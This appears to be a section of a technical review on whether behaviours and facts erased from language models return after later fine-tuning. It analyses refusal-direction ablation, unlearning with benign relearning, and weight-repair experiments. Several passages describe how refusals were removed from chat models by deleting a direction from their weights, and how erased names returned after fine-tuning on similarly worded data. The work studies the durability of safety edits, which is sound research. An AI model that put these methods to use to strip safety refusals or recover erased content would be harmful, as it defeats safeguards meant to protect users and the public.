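To test whether reversal is necessary, the experimenter can prevent it during training. *FedCARE* (2026) uses this idea to repair a model after erasure when many participants train it together. It removes any part of an update that points back towards the weights before erasure. If v is the direction of −E, with length 1, one such filter is

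U_safe = U − max(0, U·v) v

In the clause networks, this filter would remove nearly all movement of the target's weights wherever the update points back along the edit. If the clause still returned, the cause would have to be changes in the biases, the output weights or the weights of other clauses. If recovery stopped while the networks still detected the controls at a high rate, that would be strong evidence for directed recovery.

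An uneven edit would remove the symmetry problem. In a positive neuron with four weights of 1 and a bias of −3, setting one weight to zero makes the clause undetectable. This edit is (−1, 0, 0, 0). Later training that raised all four weights equally would have a parallel fraction of 0.5, while training that retraced the edit would have a fraction of 1.

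## Language models whose refusals return while the edit stays

Glass and colleagues found nearly the reverse of the two-layer result in full-sized language models. They edited five chat models to stop them refusing harmful requests, then gave them ordinary further training. Many of the refusals returned, although the training cancelled less than 1% of the edit.

### An edit that removes one direction

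Each layer of a language model adds its results to a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, which later layers read. A matrix W that writes to this stream turns its input z into the output Wz. Let d be a direction in the stream, of length 1, that is linked to refusing. The edit is

W′ = W − d dᵀW

We call dᵀW the pattern along d. It is a row of numbers, one for each entry of z, that sets how much the matrix writes along d. The edit makes this pattern zero, so the matrix writes nothing along d for any input. Its output at right angles to d stays the same.

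For example, if a matrix has the rows (3, 4) and (1, 2), and d points along the first output, the pattern along d is (3, 4), which has length 5. The edit replaces the first row with zeros and leaves the second unchanged.

Multiplying the subtracted term by a number between 0 and 1 weakens the direction instead of removing it, and adding the term strengthens it. Glass and colleagues removed the refusal direction completely from three Llama models, one with 3 billion weights and two with 8 billion. They weakened it in Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B by amounts that varied between layers. They also made a separate copy of each of the five models and strengthened the direction for short answers in it.

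### Which behaviours returned

Separate copies of each edited model then went through two kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers, here 262,144 from a general collection called OpenOrca. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own answers, another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Both kinds of training could change every weight.

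The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused, as judged by another language model. The last column is a control in which Glass and colleagues fine-tuned the original models without editing them.

| Model | Original | After edit | Edit, then supervised | Edit, then RLHF | Supervised only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
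| Llama-3-8B | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.94 |

Supervised fine-tuning restored 69% of the lost refusals on average, ranging from 44% in Llama-3-8B to slightly over 100% in SOLAR. The two models whose edit only weakened the direction recovered the most. A partial edit may be easier to overcome, but these models also come from different families, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

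The refusal rate hardly changed after RLHF. This doesn't show that RLHF generally affects refusals less, because its learning rate was ten times lower and it ran for about 420 steps instead of 1,024. RLHF also rewards only answers the model produces, and the edited models rarely refused. Glass and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to the training method.

In the control, models that were fine-tuned without being edited kept refusing. Glass and colleagues take this as confirmation that the edited models were recovering from the edit rather than learning to refuse from the new data. But four of the five original models already refused at least 96% of the requests, so the data could hardly have raised their scores. Only SOLAR had room to improve, and its refusal rate rose from 0.60 to 0.79 without any edit, so it probably did learn some refusing from the data. Measured against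 0.79, the edited SOLAR model had regained only about 77% of its refusals.

The edit for short answers cut the average answer from 108 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 61. After supervised fine-tuning, the average was 69. Answers from the three Llama models stayed as short or became shorter, but SOLAR's grew from 72 tokens to 128, just above the 127 before the edit. After RLHF, the average was 59 tokens, against 96 for unedited models with the same training, so the shortness came mostly from the edit. Glass and colleagues report no matching control for supervised fine-tuning, which might lengthen SOLAR's answers even without the edit.

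The Llama results count against the simplest version of the random-drift explanation. The same fine-tuning data and settings restored about half of these models' refusals, but their answers stayed as short as the edit had made them. If any weight change of that size could undo an edit, both behaviours should have come back. However, nobody matched the two edits for depth, so the edit that shortened answers may have been deeper and therefore harder to undo.

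### Measuring what is left of the edit

Glass and colleagues measured how much of the pattern along d returned, using what they call the vector recovery ratio. With W0, W1 and W2 for a matrix before the edit, after it and after further training, the ratio is

ρ = (‖dᵀW2‖ − ‖dᵀW1‖) / (‖dᵀW0‖ − ‖dᵀW1‖)

This measure is 0 if the pattern is still as long as the edit left it, and 1 if the pattern has regained its original length. It averaged 0.004 over all 20 runs and never exceeded 0.02. In the runs where supervised fine-tuning restored 69% of the refusals, it averaged 0.010.

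This ratio compares lengths, so it doesn't record which way the pattern changed. When the edit removes d completely, dᵀW1 is zero and the formula reduces to

ρ = ‖dᵀU‖ / ‖dᵀW0‖

where U is the update made by later training. The ratio is then just the size of the update along d. In the small example, an update that adds (0.06, 0.08) to the empty first row restores 2% of the old pattern, (3, 4). An update of (−0.08, 0.06) is at right angles to the old pattern and restores none of it. Both have a ratio of 0.02.

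The ratio behaves differently after a partial edit. If the edit only halves the pattern, to (1.5, 2), adding (0.06, 0.08) gives a ratio of 0.04, while adding (−0.08, 0.06) gives 0.0008, because a small sideways change barely lengthens a pattern that is already there. The average of 0.004 therefore mixes two different quantities. The small effect of sideways changes probably explains why the ratio was only 0.0004 for short answers after supervised fine-tuning, even though the update along that direction was 1.35% as long as the original pattern.

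The reversal fraction has neither problem, because it measures only movement back along the edit. It averaged 0.09% over all the runs and 0.27% in the refusal runs with supervised fine-tuning. The highest value was 0.79%, in the SOLAR run that regained the most refusals, so over 99% of the edit remained even in that run.

Cancelling such a small part of the edit could restore the behaviour if the edit had left refusal just below a threshold. An experimenter could settle this without any training, by removing 99% of the pattern instead of all of it and counting the refusals. Glass and colleagues don't report this test. It would be surprising if the last 1% made the difference between refusing 6% of harmful requests and refusing 61%.

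### Neither random nor a reversal

Glass and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the weights proportionally more along the edited direction, d, than along random directions. The update's length along d was 1.21% of the original pattern's length along d, compared with 0.55% for 1,000 random directions. When they calculated the ratio separately for each run and averaged the results, the relative change along d was 2.9 times as large.

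This is evidence against an update with no preferred direction, but it doesn't show that the extra movement is related to recovery. The ratio was 4.1 in the refusal runs with RLHF, where almost no refusals returned, and 2.5 in those with supervised fine-tuning, where most did. The ratio can also be high because the original pattern is short, since the measure divides by the pattern's length. Random directions are also a weak comparison, because other meaningful directions might have moved just as much.

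The update along d was nearly at right angles to the original pattern, with an average cosine of 0.071. Glass and colleagues say this leaves about 93% of the update pointing away from a reversal. That figure comes from subtracting the cosine from 1, which understates the share. Since 0.071² is about 0.005, about 99.5% of the update's squared length was at right angles to the pattern.

However, the measured average of 0.071 is well above the 0.012 expected by chance for vectors with 4,096 entries, so the updates seem to have pointed slightly towards the old pattern. This tendency may have nothing to do with refusal, because the average covers only six runs, all on Llama models, and real updates are less evenly spread than the random vectors used to calculate the chance level.

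Glass and colleagues also compared recovery in behaviour with recovery in the weights. They found no significant correlation across the 20 runs (r = 0.23, p = 0.32) and conclude that the two are largely independent. But with so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for r is about −0.24 to 0.61, so a fairly strong link is still possible. The calculation also combines both edits and both kinds of training, and it measures weight recovery with ρ, which has the problems described above. The small reversal fractions are much better evidence than the lack of a significant correlation.

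### A small update can still restore some of the output

The argument that refusals return while the edit stays is based on the weights, but a model's behaviour depends on the output those weights produce for particular inputs. A matrix can regain much of its output along d for a few important inputs even though nearly all of the edit remains.

Suppose the original pattern along d has length 1, and a harmful request produces an input z of length 1 whose cosine with that pattern is 0.07. The original matrix writes 0.07 along d, and the edited matrix writes nothing. If training then adds a new pattern equal to 0.02 times z, the matrix writes 0.02 along d, or 29% of the original amount. But the reversal fraction is only 0.02 × 0.07 = 0.0014, or 0.14%.

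The numbers in this example are close to the measured ones. In the refusal runs with supervised fine-tuning, the update along d was 2.1% as long as the original pattern, and the example's cosine matches the reported average. The example is a best case for recovery along d, because the whole update is fitted to a single input, while real training has to fit thousands. Still, it shows that the intact edit doesn't prove the model has stopped using d to refuse.

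An experimenter could answer this by giving the fine-tuned model harmful requests and comparing the amount written along d in its activations with the amounts in the original and edited models. Removing d a second time would be more decisive, because the refusals would disappear again if they still depended on d and stay only if the model was using another route. Glass and colleagues expect the refusals to stay, but they did not run the test.

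They also measured only two types of weight matrix, those that write the outputs of the attention blocks and the feed-forward blocks. They did not measure the input embedding, which turns words into the first entries of the residual stream, or the attention matrices that read from the stream. Changes to these weights could alter how the model responds to a harmful request without changing the measured part of the edit.

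### Other routes to a refusal

A behaviour can return while the edit stays intact only if the model has another way to produce it. Several experiments suggest that chat models have the parts needed to do this.

Recognising that a request is harmful is separate from refusing it. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the original chat models' activations. They applied the same probes, unchanged, to 138 fine-tuned versions. Refusals had weakened in 84 of these versions, and one complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. But at the last word of the request, the probes still ranked a harmful request above a harmless one at least 99.8% of the time in every version. The difference between the two kinds of request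 had shrunk only later, just before the answer began.

If an edit to refusal also leaves this recognition in place, later training only has to reconnect it to the words of a refusal. But ordinary training, rather than the removal of a direction, had weakened the refusals in these models. Also, a probe can show that a signal is present, but not that the model uses it.

Models also have more than one way to decline. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, incomplete questions and tasks that the model can't perform. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. After the researchers removed the direction for unsafe requests, the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete, unanswerable and unsupported requests.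 An edited model may therefore still be able to decline such requests, and later training could extend this ability to harmful ones.

Those other routes may not be fully separate. When Joad and colleagues removed a single direction estimated from all 11 kinds of request together, refusals fell for every kind. This suggests that the refusals share a common core, and a route that passes through it might still depend partly on d.

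Models can learn to refuse without their original refusal direction if they are trained to do so. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) repeatedly trained models to refuse while blocking all the refusal directions found so far, using 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. In one Llama model, blocking all ten of the directions they found raised the share of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. Because they designed this training to produce backup routes to refusal, the result doesn't show that everyday fine-tuning will do the same.

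The refusal direction itself can also shift. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked it in three language models during instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The direction drifted in all three, fastest early in training. If a new refusal direction has a cosine of 0.8 with d, its component at right angles to d is 0.6 times as long as the new direction, and the edited matrices can still write along that component. The model could then regain refusals without restoring anything along d.

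### Tracing a detour

Glass and colleagues inferred the detour because refusals returned while the edit stayed intact, and they acknowledge that they did not trace it. They had already proposed "alternate pathways" in the abstract of an earlier version, *Does Downstream Fine-Tuning Undo Embedded Activation Steering?*, after finding vector recovery below 2%.

The clearest evidence that behaviour can change while an edit stays in place comes from inserted facts. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, changed facts in language models by editing a few layers, then fine-tuned the models on other material. The models stopped giving many of the new facts. Surprisingly, training only the unedited layers removed more of the new facts than training every layer, even though the edited weights could not move and their reversal fraction was therefore zero. A model that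 loses a new fact has not necessarily recovered the old one, since it may now give a different wrong answer.

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) trained a Llama model to give bad financial advice, which also made 40% of its answers to unrelated questions harmful or otherwise misaligned. To prevent this spread, they penalised growth in 20 internal features at layer 20 of 32. The strongest penalty cut the rate to 2.8% after one pass through the training data, but the bad behaviour gradually returned with more passes, even though the penalty was still in force. They also tested where in the model the behaviour bypassed the penalised features.

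They first tested whether changes in later layers were bypassing the block. The bad behaviour still returned with layers 21 to 32 frozen, so changes in those layers were not necessary. They then replaced the layer 20 activations with the original model's while the affected model wrote each word, and the bad behaviour disappeared. The signal must therefore have passed through layer 20, but outside the 20 blocked features. A new search found other features there that could produce the behaviour, and penalising these as well kept the rate of bad behaviour lower.

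This is much stronger evidence of a detour than a comparison of weights, although the case is not the same. The bad advice in the training data kept pushing the model towards the behaviour, so the model was learning it rather than recovering it. The same tests would work on a model that has regained its refusals. An even simpler one is to repeat the fine-tuning while removing any part of the update that writes along d:

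U_blocked = U − d dᵀU

Applying this to every matrix that writes to the residual stream would keep a complete edit intact throughout training. If the refusals still returned, the model could not be producing them by writing along d again.

### A few hundred refusals

It is also unclear whether the model recovered its refusals or relearned them. About 0.1% of the OpenOrca examples were refusals, some 260 in total, or one every four training steps. Glass and colleagues included them on purpose to see whether the edit would survive some training against it.

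In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) restored refusals with a single training example. They first fine-tuned chat models on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, after which Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 95.5% of test requests. They then trained it for ten passes on one harmful question paired with a polite refusal, and the rate fell to 0%. The same training lowered the rate from 98.8% to 10.0% in a Qwen model and from 98.5% to 16.4% in a Mistral model, slightly below each model's rate before the harmful fine-tuning.

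The comparison is inexact. Zhang and colleagues trained on a single example, carefully chosen from 256 candidates, whereas the OpenOrca refusals were scattered among more than a quarter of a million other answers. Training had also overridden the refusals in Zhang and colleagues' models, while Glass and colleagues directly removed a direction. Still, the result makes it plausible that 260 refusals could cause most of the recovery.

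A single example of refusal probably reactivates an ability the model already has, since one example can hardly teach a model which requests are harmful. The test, by Deeb and Roger's criterion, is to give the same OpenOrca training to a comparable model that never learned to refuse. If that model also refused about 60% of harmful requests, the edited models could have relearned the behaviour. If it refused far fewer, most of the recovery would come from restoring the earlier ability.

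Removing the refusals from the training data would instead test whether the behaviour returns only when training opposes the edit. Glass and colleagues suggest varying the share of refusals for this reason. Their results for short answers are tentative evidence that opposition matters, since the data contained little that directly contradicted brevity and the Llama models stayed brief. However, SOLAR went back to giving long answers, which complicates this interpretation.

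### Why the two-layer result looks so different

Kodama and colleagues reported parallel fractions near 1, while the updates in the language models were almost entirely at right angles to the edit. Part of this difference comes from the measures used. A parallel fraction near 1 can occur even when less than 1% of the edit is reversed, and the two-layer study doesn't give the edit lengths needed to calculate how much was reversed.

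The contrast remains even when the measures match. In a matrix with 4,096 output directions, an update spread evenly over all of them would have 1/64 of its length along each one. If the update's component along d is 2.9 times that long and has a cosine of 0.071 with the old pattern, the parallel fraction for the whole matrix is roughly 0.003. This estimate assumes that the original patterns were about equally long in every direction, but no reasonable correction would bring it close to 1.

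Vector size also matters. Kodama and colleagues compared only four to eight weights at a time, and the structure of their task tended to move those weights together. A pattern in a language model has thousands of entries, so an update can go in many more directions that don't follow the line of the edit.

The edits were also made differently. Gradient ascent and task vectors both come from training, so they move the weights in directions that training on related examples tends to use, and later training may well use those directions again. The refusal edit comes from a formula that removes a matrix's output along d for every possible input, including inputs that never occur in the fine-tuning data. Nothing in fine-tuning pushes the weights to restore the part of the removed pattern that its examples don't use, just as training a linear network doesn't change any part of an edit outside the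 span of the training inputs.

Finally, the training data differed. The non-target training in the two-layer networks contained no examples of the erased clause, so the networks could recover it only through what the clauses shared. The OpenOrca data included refusals, so training on it could strengthen any mechanism that produced them, whether or not it used the old weights. To test which of these differences matters most, an experimenter could erase refusals from one language model by gradient ascent and from another by removing d, match the two for depth, and fine-tune both on the same data. A much larger reversal fraction after gradient ascent would suggest that the kind of edit is the main cause.

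## A shift shared by many facts, and a random direction as control

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (October 2026) studied forgetting that fine-tuning causes by accident. Their models lost old facts while learning new ones, then recalled many of the old facts again as the same training continued. Because nobody erased these facts deliberately, the results can't show directly why an erased behaviour returns. But the paper includes a test that the erasure studies lack, which compares removing one part of the weight change with removing a random change of the same size.

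### Forgetting that leaves the knowledge in place

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, introduced the term spurious forgetting for a drop in performance without a loss of knowledge. They trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then taught it about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. But when they retrained the model on half of the old questions, it answered nearly all of the other half correctly. It still answered 96% of them correctly when the retraining came at the end of the new training.

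Zheng and colleagues think the first 150 steps undid what the model had learned about how to answer, not the facts. In those steps, the weights moved in nearly the same set of directions as when the model learned to answer the old questions. Like the parallel fraction, this comparison ignores the sign, so the result would be the same whether the steps undid the earlier learning or added to it. Their maps of the loss are better evidence, because at the start of the new training, the direction that lowered the loss on the new questions raised it on the old ones. Wang (2025), in *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning*, adds that the disruption mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer.

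### A collapse that reverses itself

Zheng and colleagues needed some of the old questions to bring the rest back, but Palit and colleagues found a case where new facts alone were enough. They trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. For each attribute, the researchers randomly split the possible answers into two halves, one for group A and one for group B. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

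Recall of group A's facts collapsed, partly returned while the model trained only on the new people, and then slowly declined. In a version with the feed-forward blocks that most language models have, recall fell to 53% by step 30, recovered to 93% and later declined to 75%. Recall of group B's facts barely changed during the collapse. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of the old facts did not collapse but declined slowly, to 94% after 1,000 steps.

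At the lowest point, the model still ranked the right answer first among the answers in group A's half for 97% of group A's facts. The facts were still in the weights, but the model was ranking answers from the other half above the right ones.

### How one shift hides many facts

A much simpler network goes through the same collapse, recovery and erosion. In this network, each fact has a key, which stands for the question, and a value, which is the answer. The key of fact i is

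k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i

Here μ is a direction that all the keys share, much as questions about birthplaces share similar wording. The vector e_i is a random direction specific to each fact, and α sets how much the keys have in common. The network multiplies the key by a weight matrix to get a hidden state, rescales that state to a fixed length, and uses a second matrix to score the possible answers.

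Training on a new fact changes the first matrix, which also moves the hidden states of the old facts. Each old state moves in proportion to the overlap between its key and the new one. The specific parts of two keys hardly overlap, so the overlap between any two keys is about α. The hidden state h_a of an old fact therefore changes at the rate

dh_a/dt ≈ −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the gradient of the loss at the new facts' hidden states, averaged over those facts. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old states move together. In simulations with α = 0.5, this approximation stayed within 16% of the true movement until the end of the collapse.

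The direction of this common shift depends on the new answers. At first, the model should favour neither half of the answers for people it has never seen. But the right answers for the new facts are all in one half, so every new fact pushes the scores towards that half. Suppose that for an old fact, the model gives the right answer, Boston, a score of 5, Chicago, from the same half, a score of 3, and Denver, from the other half, a score of 2. If the shift adds 4 to every answer in Denver's half, Denver wins with 6. Boston still beats Chicago by 2, and it will win again if the shift goes away.

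### Why training takes the shift back

Removing the shift strengthens the part of a hidden state that identifies the fact, because the network rescales every hidden state to the same length. Suppose the identifying part has a length of 3, and the shift adds a part of length 4 at right angles to it. The whole state then has a length of 5, so after rescaling, the identifying part is three fifths as strong as it would be without the shift.

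Early in training, the identifying parts of the new facts point confidently to wrong answers. The shift weakens them, which lowers the loss, so training makes the shift larger. Once the model has learned the individual facts, their identifying parts point to the right answers, and weakening them raises the loss. Training then reduces the shift, which also uncovers the old facts.

Palit and colleagues derived an equation for how fast the shift grows or shrinks. One term measures how much the shared direction still helps the model choose the right answers, and it falls to nearly zero once the guesses have moved to the correct half. The other term, which depends on the identifying parts of the new facts, enlarges the shift while those parts favour wrong answers and reduces it once they favour right ones. With measured values, a more exact version of the equation predicted the size of the shift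 to within 1% of its range. Without rescaling, the restoring term disappears and the collapse is permanent.

The restoring force fades as the model stops making errors on the new facts, so the recovery is incomplete. The small overlaps between the specific parts of the keys also push each old fact in its own direction, and nothing reverses those changes, which cause the slow erosion. When the researchers blocked the shared shift at every training step in the simple network, the collapse did not happen, but recall of the old facts after 5,000 steps was 45%, compared with 51% without the block.

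The timing of the recovery fits this explanation. In a small transformer without feed-forward blocks, changing the learning rate and batch size moved the lowest point from step 34 to step 100, but the model had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. This links the recovery to learning the new facts rather than to the number of steps. The distance the weights have moved could also play a role, since a higher learning rate speeds up both the learning and the movement.

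This is a form of directed recovery, because training moves a shared feature back towards its original value. The reason differs from that in a linear network, where training undoes an edit to repair answers that the edit damaged. Here, training creates the shift to help with the new facts and later removes it for the same reason.

### Removing the shift and removing a random direction

To test whether the common shift caused the collapse in the small transformer, the researchers averaged the change in answer scores across group A's facts about each attribute, then subtracted that average from each fact's scores. In the version with feed-forward blocks, this raised recall at its lowest point from 53% to 99%. The smaller changes specific to each fact also mattered, because the shift brought many facts close to the threshold and these changes pushed them over it. The smaller changes did not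 cause a collapse without the shift.

They then looked for the same effect in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model with about a billion weights. The 422 old facts concerned matters such as companies' headquarters and people's citizenship. The new facts were either about invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages, or about real products and their manufacturers. No new answer began with the same token as an old answer.

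The old facts appear in many different kinds of prompt, so there was no single group of hidden states to average. The researchers worked on the weights instead. Any weight change can be written as a sum of simple pieces, each of which responds to one pattern in a matrix's input and writes along one direction in its output. The largest piece is the top singular component, σ1u1v1ᵀ, where v1 is the input pattern, u1 the output direction and σ1 the strength. They subtracted this piece from the update to each of 112 weight matrices:

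W_repaired = W − σ1u1v1ᵀ

The control was to subtract a random matrix of the same length that also had only one input pattern and one output direction. The table gives recall at two points in training. Before fine-tuning, recall of the old facts was 87%.

| New facts | Step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, top direction removed | Old facts, random direction removed | New facts, as trained | New facts, top direction removed |
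|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% | 66% |

Removing the top direction at step 80 restored about 83% of the recall of old facts that the model had lost while learning about invented people. A random change to the weights with the same norm restored none, which counts against the idea that almost any sufficiently large change restores recall. Kodama and colleagues' two-layer experiment lacked this control.

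The control is limited because it is not surprising that the random change had no effect. The top direction held about 15% of the squared length of a typical update, so the random change was only about 39% as long as the full update. A random matrix also does little to any particular input. If a layer's inputs have 2,000 entries, a random pattern typically picks up about 2% of an input's length, while the top direction responds to a pattern that many of the training examples share.

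The random control also doesn't move the weights back. If the whole fine-tuning update is treated as the edit, removing its top direction gives a reversal fraction of about 0.15, while removing a random direction gives one near zero. A further control would remove other parts of the update, or shrink all of it, so that the weights move as far as they do when the top direction is removed. Palit and colleagues don't report that test, but they did compare the repaired model with earlier points in its training. For real products, the repair worked better than stopping the training sooner. When both models recalled 34% of the new facts, the repaired model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unrepaired one 73%.

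The evidence linking the top direction to the common shift is also less direct in OLMo. In the small transformer with feed-forward blocks, removing the top direction at the lowest point changed the hidden states almost exactly along the common shift, with a cosine of 0.97. The researchers could not measure the shift this way in OLMo, so they inferred that it worked similarly.

### New facts that keep the old ones hidden

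OLMo's recall of the old facts partly returned by itself after training on invented people, but after training on real products it kept falling, even once the model had learned every new fact. Removing the top direction restored most of the lost recall in both cases, so much of the knowledge was still in the model.

Palit and colleagues attribute this to how much a subject reveals about its answer. A person's employer can't be inferred from an invented name, so the model has to learn each answer separately, and the shared shift eventually interferes. For products, the kind of product narrows down the manufacturer, since a car model is probably made by a carmaker. The shared shift therefore keeps helping with the new facts, and training tends to leave it in place.

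When old and new facts share features, training on the new facts can hide the old ones or restore them, depending on whether the shift still helps with the new material. More sharing therefore does not necessarily mean more recovery.

The comparison isn't conclusive, because people and products differ in other ways and the researchers tested only one pretrained model. The model also learned the products much faster, reaching 46% recall by step 80 versus 3% for the invented people. A cleaner test would train one copy of the model on the real products and another on the same products with their manufacturers shuffled.

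Recall can also rise for a more general reason. In the first 25 to 30 steps, OLMo's recall of the old facts rose from 87% to about 93%, although none of them appeared in the training data. The new documents all stated facts, which made the model more likely to continue a prompt with an answer instead of other text. For every old fact that became correct, the model had already ranked the right answer first among the possible answers.

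### From accidental forgetting to deliberate erasure

These experiments support structured change over random change, but the training reversed a shift that the same training had made. A developer's edit might not contain such a shift. Gradient ascent on many similar questions could create one, because the questions share features and every step lowers the scores of their answers. Training on a retain set might then remove it. Even if the shift remained, later training would remove it only if doing so helped with the later material.

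An experimenter could test this by removing the top singular direction of the edit from an erased model. If this restored the behaviour, and removing other parts of the edit of the same length didn't, a shared shift would be hiding the behaviour. The experimenter could then fine-tune the erased model on unrelated material and measure whether the recovery update specifically cancelled that direction. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) uses random directions as a control when comparing the internal representations of deliberately erased models with those of retrained models, but it doesn't use them to restore behaviour.

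### Repairs that remove a different part

The top direction isn't always the harmful part of an update. To repair fine-tuned models, Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, kept the strongest singular directions of each update and removed the many weak ones, which they regard as noise left by training. For a square matrix, they kept only directions stronger than about 2.9 times the median. In one matrix of a Llama model, only 30 of 3,072 directions passed this cutoff.

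They applied this repair to 14 fine-tuned models. Across the 30 test scores that had fallen by at least three points, it recovered 81% of the loss on average, while the models kept 97% of their accuracy on the task they had been fine-tuned for.

The repair also makes the update much shorter. In a Qwen model fine-tuned on pronoun puzzles, it left the update only 31% as long as the original. Much of the recovery may therefore come from moving the weights back toward their original values in any way. Abro and Tahir tested this by comparing repairs that left the update at more similar lengths. When their method left the update half as long, the model solved 90% of a set of school maths problems. It solved 91% when they halved every weight change, and 92% when they reset randomly chosen weights to their original values until the update was 35% as long.

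Their method kept more of the gains from fine-tuning. On a test of everyday reasoning where fine-tuning had raised the score, it scored 87%, compared with 61% for halving and 47% for random resetting. So the choice of directions mattered much more for keeping these gains than for recovering the model's maths.

This doesn't contradict the random control in OLMo. Resetting even randomly chosen weights moves the model towards its original weights, while adding or subtracting a random matrix moves it in an unrelated direction. Only the random matrix control tests whether change without a preferred direction can restore an ability.

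### A shared direction that restores almost nothing

A large shared direction can also be a poor target for repair. In *A Deafening Silence*, also from October 2026, Han, Song and Park trained language models on new text, mostly Korean, and measured how much worse they became at predicting other kinds of text. They traced much of the forgetting to the output embeddings, the rows of weights that score each token. A token that never appears in the new text is always a wrong answer, so training keeps lowering its score. The gradient for each such token is tiny, but the widely used Adam optimiser divides each update by the gradient's usual size, so small, consistent gradients produce full-sized steps.

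In the three models trained on Korean, the shared direction accounted for between 66% and 81% of the squared length of the change to the unused tokens' embeddings, yet removing it after training recovered almost none of the loss. Removing it earlier hardly helped, since the best recovery in a Qwen model stayed between 1.7% and 2.5% across six points in training. In OLMo 2 1B, removing it fully left the model worse at Korean than it was before Korean training.

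The rest of the change, which compensates for the shared part, seems to have protected the old abilities. When Han, Song and Park removed this compensating part and kept the shared direction, forgetting became 1.6 to 2.4 times as bad. Preventing the change by slowing updates to rarely used output embeddings during training worked much better. It reduced forgetting by 39% to 68% in seven settings, with little or no loss of new learning on average.

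Both October studies repaired weights in OLMo 2 1B. Palit and colleagues edited the matrices inside the transformer's blocks, but not the output embeddings, and counted correct answers. Han, Song and Park edited the output embeddings and measured the average loss on ordinary text.

The language of the training data may explain much of the contrast, because Korean text leaves many English tokens unused. When Han, Song and Park instead fine-tuned two models with separate output embeddings on English instructions, freezing those embeddings prevented less than 3% of the forgetting, while freezing the feed-forward blocks prevented 28% in one model and 40% in the other. Palit and colleagues' new facts were also in English, so most of the forgetting was probably in the blocks, where their repair could act on it.

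## Whether the training data must resemble what was erased

If random drift explains recovery, the content of the data used in later training shouldn't matter, whereas directed recovery requires data that shares features with the erased material, as the clauses with common variables did in the small networks of Kodama and colleagues. Most experiments favour directed recovery on this point, but the shared features that matter are often something other than subject.

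### From shared topics to shared wording

Benign relearning is the return of erased content after fine-tuning on data that doesn't contain it. Hu and colleagues, who recovered the *Harry Potter* passage with character descriptions, attributed it to the training data being close in topic to the erased content. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* describes the benchmark they built in 2025 to test this, with training data at three distances from the erased subject. For a model that had lost *Harry Potter* trivia, the closest data described Harry himself, the next closest covered wizards and magic, and the most distant was "Lorem ipsum", a mock-Latin filler text. Recovery was strongest with the closest data and weakest with the most distant.

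The comparison was flawed because Hu and colleagues measured recovery after one pass through each dataset, so the model trained for more steps on the larger ones. When the 2026 researchers used the same number of steps for every dataset and took the best score reached during training, most of the advantage of topical data disappeared. In the *Harry Potter* test, even the filler restored about as much as the descriptions of Harry.

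The success of the filler may not support random drift, because the score measured only how closely the model's wording matched the original model's answers. Gradient ascent can damage a model's general fluency, and any training that repairs this damage could raise the score without restoring any facts.

A cleaner test used TOFU, a collection of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 invented authors. The researchers erased ten authors from a Llama 2 model and tested whether it could still give their full names. They then fine-tuned it on one of two datasets. The topic set asked other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The syntax set asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test questions.

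The main measure of syntactic similarity counts the single-character edits needed to turn one string into another:

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer string

Turning "cat" into "cart" takes one edit, so their similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the syntax set and 0.23 for the topic set. The syntax set also scored higher on similarity in parts of speech (0.64 against 0.34) and in grammatical structure (0.50 against 0.15).

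The table gives the share of erased names that returned in one comparison. The last column shows a control model that had never trained on the ten authors.

| Fine-tuning steps | Erased model, topic set | Erased model, syntax set | Control, either set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% | 0% |

The control rules out new learning, so training on the syntax set restored the names rather than teaching them. The failure of the topic set is more surprising, because its questions often contained the very names that the model had to produce. These questions also came from the erased batch, so the model should have made large errors on them, and training should have moved its weights far. If random drift explained the recovery, the topic set should have restored the names about as well as the syntax set. However, the researchers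 don't report how far the weights moved, and with only ten erased authors, one name changes the score by about ten points.

The syntax set also restored more names than the topic set after two other erasure methods, and it restored names in a smaller model, Phi-1.5.

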